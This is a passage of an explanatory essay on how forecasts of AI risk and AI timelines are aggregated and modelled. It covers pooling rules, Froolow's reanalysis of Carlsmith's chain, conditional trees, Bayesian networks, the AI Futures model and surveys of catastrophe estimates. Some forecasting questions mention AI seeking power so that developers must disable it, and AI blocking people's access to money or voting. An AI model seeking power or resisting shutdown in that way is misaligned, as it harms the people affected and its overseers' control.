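Multiplying medians causes a similar problem. In 2023 the company Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters about Carlsmith's premises, and their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. The product of those medians is 0.2%, a fifth of the group's 1% estimate for the whole chain.

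The 41% depends on using a linear pool. Applying the logarithmic pool to the four combinations of A and B gives 25% for each, the same answer as multiplying the pooled steps. People who disagree about whether advanced AI will be controllable at all hold rival theories, and the linear pool is the better choice for combining rival theories. The logarithmic pool's 25% would be defensible if their disagreement were random error around a shared view, but that is hard to believe.

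### "Dissolving AI Risk"

How to interpret a much-discussed reanalysis of Carlsmith's chain depends on the same issue. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Froolow (2022) surveyed 42 people from three online communities interested in the subject. The questions assumed that someone builds AGI, and separated loss of control from deliberate misuse. Froolow then used a computer to build 5,000 artificial chains, picking a random respondent's answer for each step and multiplying the answers in each chain.

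More than half of these chains put the risk below 3%. Froolow summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 1.6%. The result is low because a single low probability pulls down the whole product and a high one can't offset it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a step at 100% leaves that unchanged. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and that finding out whether we do is worth a lot of money.

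Readers objected that if the chains represent possible worlds, as the essay suggests, the overall probability is their plain average, 9.65%. The 1.6% figure can't be right on that reading, because the 7.6% of chains with a risk above 35% alone contribute at least 2.7 percentage points to the overall probability. Froolow replied that the preference for the geometric mean was weak and that the spread of results mattered more than any single number.

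The plain average is also flawed, because each artificial chain mixes answers from different people and so loses any tendency for the same person to be pessimistic throughout. In the example with two forecasters, this method would produce chains of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. One reader pointed out that, with enough simulations, the average must approach the product of the average answers to each step. Froolow checked and got 9.74%, so the 9.65% is itself a case of averaging before multiplying. Keeping each respondent's own answers together raised even the geometric mean, from 1.6% to 2.3%.

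A few extreme answers also had a large influence. When Froolow removed outliers from each step, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Froolow defended the focus on the spread with an analogy. A homeowner hears that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that one local electrician did terrible work. The risk is either 1% or 50%, depending on who wired the house, and the owner should find out which. This is sensible advice, but the survey doesn't show that AI risk has the same structure. A respondent who says 50% may believe that the outcome depends on pure chance, or may think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%. Only in the second case would the respondent expect to learn anything by investigating.

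### Conditional trees and the value of a question

A more direct approach is to ask people what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. A conditional tree starts from an "ultimate question", here whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and branches on earlier events that would raise or lower the probability people assign to it.

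1. Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would shift it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening.
2. A team that included the interviewers turned these ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
3. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of AI risk spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings from colleagues standing in for worried experts, to select most of a shortlist of 13.
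4. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and 11 worried experts answered random subsets. They gave the chance of each event and the chance of extinction if it happened.

The survey software prompted people to revise impossible answers. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance, and extinction a 3% chance if that event happens, can't put the overall chance of extinction at 1%.

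The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, the amount by which someone expects the answer to change their forecast. They measured changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. Write u for the present chance of extinction, v for the chance if the event happens and w for the chance if it doesn't. The usual formula is then

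value = P(event) × D(v, u) + P(no event) × D(w, u)

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). Dividing by the value of a question that would settle the matter completely, −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), gives the share of the uncertainty that the question should remove. The table applies this to three invented events, for someone who gives extinction a 2% chance.

| Chance of the event | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it doesn't | Share of uncertainty removed |
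|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 10.8% |

The most useful question is about an event that is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a good deal. The event in the middle row would be terrifying, but it probably won't happen, and we would learn almost nothing from its absence.

These were the superforecasters' top five questions, with the best question from existing forecasting platforms for comparison:

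| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050 | 1.59% |
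| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |
| Best platform question: success in aligning very advanced AI | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity, and nobody had written them as indicators of extinction.

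Superforecasters and worried experts both ranked the question about blocked access first among the questions for 2030. If the answer were yes, the two groups would still disagree about the risk of extinction: the superforecasters' average estimate would rise about 13-fold, from 0.25% to a little over 3%, while the experts' would nearly double, from 17% to about 32%.

The rankings are unreliable because eight people answered most questions, so one person with a strong opinion could push a question up the list. The shortlist was also unreliable. As a check, the researchers had included a question about AI systems making purchases on their own, drawn at random from those that ranked in the bottom half for both groups, and the experts then ranked it second for 2030.

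The updates from two high-scoring questions may overlap, so we can't assume that they add together. Someone who has already learned that AI caused many deaths may barely change their forecast on hearing about frozen bank accounts. McCaslin and colleagues therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four top yes-or-no questions, a number that would double with each question added.

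### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network keeps the work manageable by recording only direct dependencies. Each event is a node, and an arrow runs to it from every event that its probability directly depends on. The forecaster supplies a probability for each combination of those "parent" events, and the joint distribution is the product:

P(all events) = product of P(each event given its parents)

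A forecaster needs at most 80 probabilities to specify a network of 20 yes-or-no events with no more than two parents each, but more than a million to specify the full joint distribution directly.

Suppose very rapid AI progress has a 30% chance, and arrows run from it to two other events:

| | If progress is rapid | If it isn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers miss a dangerous flaw | 60% | 20% | 32% |
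| Governments react too late | 70% | 20% | 35% |
| Both | 42% | 4% | 15.4% |

Multiplying the overall figures for the two events would give only 11.2%, because that ignores their shared cause. In a chain, the forecaster has to remember the shared cause at every step, whereas in a network they specify it once. A network also lets the forecaster reason from an effect back to its cause. Learning that a flaw was missed raises the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 56%, which raises the chance of a late reaction from 35% to 48%.

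The most ambitious attempt to map AI risk in this way is the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which built on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements. Its map covers different routes to advanced AI, how quickly its abilities might grow, whether safety research would help, and several ways people could lose control. Catastrophe in this map doesn't depend on one fixed sequence of events, which deals with the most persistent complaint about Carlsmith's chain. As Froolow pointed out in reply to critics, such a model can multiply probabilities where several conditions must all hold and add them where there are alternative routes.

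A network still requires judgment to choose the events and draw the arrows. Leaving out an arrow can make the network treat related events as independent, the error it is meant to prevent. Most of the probabilities also describe situations that have never occurred. One of Froolow's critics suggested building several models with different structures, calculating a result from each, and taking a weighted average, much like multiplying each person's probabilities before averaging across people.

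### Conditional and causal forecasts

An arrow in a network or a branch in a conditional tree need not represent a cause. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require this of their trees, and warning signs can be informative without it, as a smoke alarm is evidence of a fire it didn't cause. But policymakers usually want to know what effect a decision would have. Metaculus, for example, held a two-day workshop in which forecasters and subject experts evaluated policy directions for reducing AI risk.

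Suppose a government is considering a licensing law for advanced AI, and asks forecasters how likely a major AI accident is if the law passes and if it doesn't. Legislators are more likely to pass the law if the AI systems of the next few years turn out to be dangerous than if they turn out to be manageable.

| | Dangerous systems | Manageable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 40% | 60% |
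| Chance that the law passes | 70% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of an accident without it | 40% | 4% |

The law reduces the risk of an accident by a quarter whether or not systems are dangerous, but the correct conditional forecasts make it look harmful. If the law passes, there is a 70% chance that systems are dangerous, so the chance of an accident is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 3% = 21.9%. If it doesn't pass, the chance that systems are dangerous is only 20%, and the chance of an accident is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2%. The law's passing is evidence that systems are dangerous, and the conditional forecasts mix this evidence with the law's effect.

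A causal forecast asks what would happen if someone imposed or blocked the law regardless of the situation. It weights the two situations by how likely they are overall, 40% and 60%:

- with the law: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 3% = 13.8%
- without the law: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 4% = 18.4%

A legislator who read 21.9% and 11.2% as the law's effects would vote against a law that works.

Astral Codex Ten gives an election example of the same trap. A weak economy can help the Democrats win and then persist, so forecasters may correctly expect a worse economy after a Democratic victory even if the party does nothing to harm it. The post suggests splitting the forecast by other relevant facts, such as whether the economy was already weak, and comparing cases that differ only in the election result. Ten yes-or-no facts would create 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for AI forecasters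 if they become good enough at conditional questions.

Splitting works only if the list includes everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and leaves out consequences of the decision. For example, if the licensing law prevents accidents by making companies delay risky releases, comparing only futures with the same number of delays would hide that benefit.

Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody can observe the same year both with and without a law. The Forecasting Research Institute is avoiding this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on. They can then compare the forecast effect of that change with its average effect over many replays. However, skill at predicting a game may not carry over to predicting the effects of an AI law.

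## Turning forecasts into scenarios

A scenario describes how several developments could unfold together, such as the timing of automated AI research and the reactions of governments. Forecasters can produce one by simulating a model and describing a typical run. They can also choose a few scenarios in advance and forecast what would happen in each, or look for near-term questions whose answers would show which of several rival scenarios is coming true.

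### Simulating a model

The AI Futures Project uses a simulation model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the version its members released in December 2025. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system, adjusted upward to account for better algorithms.

1. The authors estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company.
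2. They project the company's computing power and research staff.
3. A program calculates how much AI speeds up the company's research at each point in time. Faster research raises effective compute, which automates more of the work. Improvements also get harder to find, which slows progress.
4. The program repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from the authors' ranges. The share of runs that reach a milestone by each year gives a cumulative curve.

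After coding, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human at this counts as a superhuman AI researcher. A later milestone, TED-AI, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The modelers say that only some of the inputs are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

The estimate in step 1 is especially hard to make. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use three methods:

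- **Coding time horizon.** METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate drops below a set level. The authors extrapolate this trend to the length they think an automated coder would need. But nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough.
- **Coding speed-up.** The authors estimate how much faster AI makes software engineers at leading AI companies, and extrapolate to the speed-up an automated coder would provide. They give this method the most weight because they are less uncertain about the finishing line.
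- **Revenue.** The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The authors extrapolate to a guess of what revenue would be when an automated coder arrives.

They also give a simple formula for the second method. If U is today's speed-up, V is the speed-up at which AI can replace the coders, and U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait in months is

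D × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were U = 2, V = 20 and D = 5. They give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today is 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
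| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Replacing the coders takes a speed-up of 32 | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about today's speed-up alone moves the date by 20 months. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

Each author weights the three methods, and the model mixes their forecasts using those weights. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But this is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they use the same model of AI research. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

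METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) checked the AI Futures Project's conclusions from outside the team and found them fairly robust to simplifying the model. Both models depend heavily on uncertain estimates of how fast algorithms improve and how much real work a given level of effective compute can automate.

### What the authors add to the model

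The published forecasts also include each author's personal adjustments. These were their dates for an automated coder in August 2026, on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Author | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

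Kokotajlo stayed close to the model's output. Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had done the same with the team's previous model, choosing a median of 2030 when the model gave December 2028. He later thought his date looked better than the model's.

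The three authors use the same model, but their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. Anyone basing a scenario on the AI Futures Model therefore needs to say whose inputs and adjustments they used.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later, a METR report sharply changed the forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted these figures into a 1.7x speed-up due to AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive on the team, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

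The team responded by extrapolating several trends and by filtering the model's runs to keep only those that match the new estimate. The table shows each method's forecast for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
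| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

When the runs also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, they gave a later date than February 2027. The authors weighed these results to reach the 2027 date in the opening section, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

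Filtering treats METR's estimate as exact, but METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace wouldn't surprise it. Suppose a speed-up of at least 1.7 had a 4% chance beforehand. Suppose also that METR's method would produce an estimate this high 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real is then

(0.04 × 80%)/(0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 10%) = 25%

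In this invented example, the filter discards runs that should still have 75% of the probability. The authors think the August model was wrong in some way, and if its 4% was too low, the 25% is too low as well. The other methods in the table also don't depend on the filter. But February 2027 is best read as conditional on METR's figure being right.

Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI and Google data suggesting that progress is slower on real research tasks than on benchmarks. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat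 below 50%.

### Why *AI 2027* was set in 2027

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until they reached an ending, rather than taking it directly from a simulation. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, and later added a second, more hopeful ending. A separate model-based forecast supported the dates.

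Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the team kept the scenario in 2027, the year they considered most likely, although Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 while they were writing it. It suggests thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower.

An invented forecast shows how far apart the mode and median can be:

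| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 17% | 42% |
| 2029 | 13% | 55% |
| 2030 | 10% | 65% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the event won't have happened by the end of that year. The median is 2029. If this forecaster published 2027 one year and 2029 the next, readers would think the forecast had slipped by two years, although nothing had changed. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers made this mistake when the December 2025 model came out, comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. The team accepts some of the blame for not publishing the old medians more prominently.

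### titotal's criticism of the original model

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the code behind the 2025 dates. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. In one version, AI's coding time horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

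4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon 45 months after any starting point. The table shows that the starting point matters little. It uses Lifland's requirement of a ten-year time horizon, assumes 2,000 working hours per year, and leaves out the speed-up from automated research.

| Time horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
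|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 117 months | 42 months |

Making the first AI system 900 times worse delays the result by only five months on the accelerating curve. titotal also objected that the 10% figure was chosen without good reason and given no uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the exact curve was fairly arbitrary but defended its general shape. They argued that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the time horizon must reach infinity at some point, and going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also thought an imperfect public model was better than unexplained intuition. A revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030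 but still gave a roughly 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

The defence of the general shape is reasonable, but it doesn't support a date as precise as 2027. The December 2025 model, run with Lifland's central inputs, predicted the superhuman coder about five years later than the comparable version of the original model. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of AI's effect on research before full automation, partly because the original model had a bug and didn't handle diminishing returns properly. Its developers said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than new evidence had.

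In 2026 the forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and then to November 2027 in August.

The team also compares *AI 2027* with what has happened since. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the real pace of events at about 70–90% of the scenario's. By November, the team estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The August figure combines many measures, while the November figure covers only one, which had been far behind the others in August. Most of the apparent jump therefore probably comes from METR's new estimate rather than a sudden change in the world.

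### Forecasting within fixed scenarios

A survey can attach numbers to scenarios without a model of AI research. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030 were much like LEAP's.

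1. Respondents divided 100% among the scenarios. As in LEAP, the question was which scenario a panel would choose, with the problems described earlier.
2. They forecast economic outcomes overall, taking every possibility into account.
3. They forecast the same outcomes on the assumption that each scenario came true.

The researchers checked that each person's scenario probabilities added up to 100% and that the overall forecasts were consistent with the conditional ones. They asked people to revise contradictory answers, and the revisions changed the group results only slightly.

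The table shows average scenario probabilities and median forecasts of annual US growth in 2045–2049. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth overall | Growth if rapid | Implied growth if not rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
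| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The AI professionals were more optimistic, with 3.0% overall and 5.3% in the rapid scenario.

A mixture formula connects the scenarios to the overall forecast:

expected growth = Σ P(scenario) × expected growth in that scenario

For the economists, this means that 2.5% = 0.14 × 3.5% + 0.86 × x, so x, the growth if progress isn't rapid, is about 2.3%. The paper's moderate forecasts lie between the overall and the rapid ones. If the economists expected 1.9% growth in the slow scenario and 2.7% in the moderate one, the formula would give

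0.386 × 1.9% + 0.474 × 2.7% + 0.14 × 3.5% = 2.5%

These two growth rates are illustrative. The calculation is also approximate, because the formula is exact for one person's expected values, while the survey reports group medians.

The formula shows why a modest overall forecast can hide a scenario of much faster growth. Growth of 3.5% would be a large change for the US economy, but a 14% chance of it raises the economists' overall forecast by only about 0.2 percentage points. A planner who saw only the overall forecast of 2.5% might conclude that economists expect AI to make little difference in any scenario.

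The same formula gives the chance of an extreme outcome when probabilities replace growth rates. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median 90th percentile for growth in 2025–2029 was 5.5%, which suggests a 10% chance of exceeding it. If growth above 5.5% is possible only in the rapid scenario, the overall chance of it is 0.14 × 10% = 1.4%.

### Questions that tell scenarios apart

In a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article, J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed starting from rival scenarios and working backwards to short-term questions. Scenario planners imagine the distant future but rarely attach probabilities, while forecasters are most reliable on narrow questions about the next year or so. A question cluster connects the two by grouping short-term questions whose answers would tend to differ depending on which scenario the world was heading for.

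One such question is how much AI revenue grows in 2026. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he would expect advanced AI sooner if revenue at least quadrupled that year, and later if it only doubled. Suppose someone gives a rapid scenario a 30% chance, and thinks revenue has a 60% chance of quadrupling in that scenario and a 20% chance otherwise.

- If revenue quadruples, the chance of the rapid scenario rises to (0.3 × 60%)/(0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%) = 56%.
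- If it doesn't, the chance falls to (0.3 × 40%)/(0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 80%) = 18%.

If a "yes" answer was 60% likely in both cases, learning the answer would leave the forecast at 30%, even if the question was interesting. Clusters differ from the conditional trees in the previous section mainly in that they start from a set of described futures instead of one ultimate question.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a related idea in the "Future Indices" for its forecasting platform, Foretell. An index combines crowd forecasts on several questions into one number that shows which way the world seems to be moving. In a simple version, the organiser takes the crowd's forecast for each question, subtracts the value that past trends would predict, and divides by the usual size of errors around the trend. Experts then set weights for how informative each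 question is. This invented index measures movement towards rapid AI progress:

| Question about next year | Trend | Crowd forecast | Usual error | Difference, in usual errors | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company's revenue | $100 billion | $130 billion | $20 billion | +1.5 | 0.5 |
| Research tasks that AI agents complete unaided | 60% | 55% | 10 points | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Spending on new data centres | $500 billion | $520 billion | $40 billion | +0.5 | 0.2 |

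The index is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.7, so the crowd expects somewhat faster movement towards the rapid scenario than past trends suggest. If a higher answer to a question were evidence against the rapid scenario, as with the number of cancelled data centres, the organiser would reverse that question's sign.

The index is useful for tracking changes from month to month, but a value of +0.7 is not a probability, and its level depends on the weights and the choice of trend. Revenue and data-centre spending tend to rise together, so including both partly counts the same news twice. A planner should also know when the questions conflict, which a single number can hide. In this example, the financial measures are ahead of the trend while the measure of what AI can do is behind it.

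### A world made of medians

Someone with a forecast for each variable might build a "central" scenario by taking the median of each one. The result can be a world that nobody expects. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI research will be automated either soon, with current methods, or much later, after new discoveries:

| World | Chance | AI research automated | Annual growth in the 2030s | Adults in the labour force |
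|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 45% | 2028 | 8% | 50% |
| They are nearly enough | 10% | 2034 | 4% | 57% |
| New discoveries are needed | 45% | 2045 | 2% | 61% |
| Median of each column | – | 2034 | 4% | 57% |

The middle world matches the medians exactly, but the forecaster gives it only a 10% chance. A government that prepared for it would be six years late in one of the two likely worlds and eleven years early in the other.

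Surveys can create the same problem when they report medians separately. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' median forecasts for around 2050 under the rapid scenario were 3.5% growth, 55% labour force participation and an 80% share of wealth for the richest tenth of households. These medians don't show whether any economist forecast all three together. Those who expected the fastest growth may, for example, have expected fewer people to leave the workforce.

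A similar trap arises in simulations when a forecaster sets every input to its median and treats the result as the typical run. titotal points out that when two uncertain quantities have long upper tails, the median of their sum is larger than the sum of their medians. Suppose automating coding and then automating research each take one, two or eight years, with equal chances and independently of each other. Each stage has a median of two years, so the run with median inputs takes four years. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 16 years, so the median total is nine years.

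Choosing a complete run whose outcome is near the median avoids impossible combinations. When the outcomes form two separate groups, as in the table above, it is better to describe one run from each group.

### Why detail makes a scenario less likely

Adding events to a story can never make it more likely, but it can make the story easier to picture and believe. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its event could happen only if the first group's did.

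The table applies this to some of the main events in *AI 2027*, with invented probabilities.

| Event added to the story | Chance, given the story so far | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research by the end of 2027 | 50% | 50% |
| The US government draws AI companies into a defence-contractor role | 50% | 25% |
| China steals the leading American AI model | 40% | 10% |
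| China then stays almost level with the United States | 60% | 6% |

Each of these steps is plausible, but the complete story has only a 6% chance. A reader who finds the story convincing may raise the 50% for the first line, although the later lines contain no evidence for it. The opposite mistake is to dismiss the first line because a later one turns out wrong. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that its scenario's section on coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate, but that the Chinese government had apparently not made the expected push to concentrate the country's AI projects.

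Scenario writers can prevent both mistakes by publishing a probability next to each major event and marking the details included only to make the story readable. Planners can then keep the events that would change their decisions and drop the rest. For example, a company deciding how to protect its models needs to consider the 40% chance of theft, but its decision may be the same whether or not China then stays level.

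## Averages that hide disagreement: estimates of catastrophe

Ten people estimate the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe this century. Their answers are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. An organiser who wants to publish one number has at least three to choose from:

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten answers | 11.9% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
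| Lowest changes from 0.01% to 0.0001% | 11.9% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Highest changes from 50% to 90% | 15.9% | 3.5% | 2.9% |

The mean is five times the geometric mean of odds. For forecasts between 10% and 90%, these two rules usually differ by only a few points. Small probabilities can differ by much larger ratios, and here the highest answer is 5,000 times the lowest. The three highest answers account for 84% of the mean. A single very low answer can cut the geometric mean by a third. The median depends only on the two middle answers.

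### Expected losses and typical opinions

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a safeguard costing $300 billion would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth buying only if we use the mean, which gives an expected saving of $593 billion. The expected saving is $175 billion using the median and $117 billion using the geometric mean of odds.

The mean is the right choice for a planner who thinks each of the ten people is equally likely to be right. Expected losses are proportional to probability, so calculating each person's saving separately and averaging the results also gives $593 billion. The median does not reflect that three of the ten expect a saving of at least $1 trillion.

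Equal weights are a strong assumption, though. Someone who enters 50% to mean "no idea" adds five points to the mean. A planner with good reason to distrust an answer should give it less weight. Switching to the median would also discard the information in careful high answers. The geometric mean of odds is a poor fit here, because people who disagree this much about catastrophe probably hold rival theories.

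The median is better for describing typical opinion, since half the group is on either side of it, but it can jump when many people choose round numbers. In ESPAI, the median chance of extinction or a similar outcome doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the 2024 question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, according to Portfolio. If a few more respondents had said 5%, the median could have stayed there. Reporting that researchers' estimate of the risk doubled would be accurate for the median but would exaggerate the change in opinion.

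### What the main surveys asked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months in 2022. It had four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to Hadshar, who wrote up its forecasts of AI timelines with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's accuracy. They defined human extinction as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

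A single figure for the whole tournament would hide that eightfold gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the XPT forecasters' estimate of the risk as roughly 3%. That matches the AI experts' estimate but not that of the superforecasters, who made up almost half of the participants.

ESPAI asked more broadly how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version has no deadline, and a future in which everyone survives but machines are permanently in control could count. In 2024 the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across the three wordings, about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

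The answers behind those averages vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the same question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The average also depends on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard. That survey changed the question's wording and answer format, so self-selection doesn't explain the whole difference.

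Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that the way surveys ask about AI catastrophe promotes the idea of an existential threat. If researchers who object refuse to answer, the average will be too high. Researchers who give a high probability of catastrophe may also worry more about something else. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer freely.

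LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about a different event. A global catastrophe here meant that more than a tenth of the world's population would die within five years, and the question was how likely AI was to cause one directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these expert medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
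|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, although the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. These forecasts are conditional, so getting an overall figure requires weighting the scenarios. In LEAP's first survey, experts gave average probabilities of 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. This is a rough estimate, because it mixes averages with medians and the scenario answers were partly predictions of how a panel would vote.

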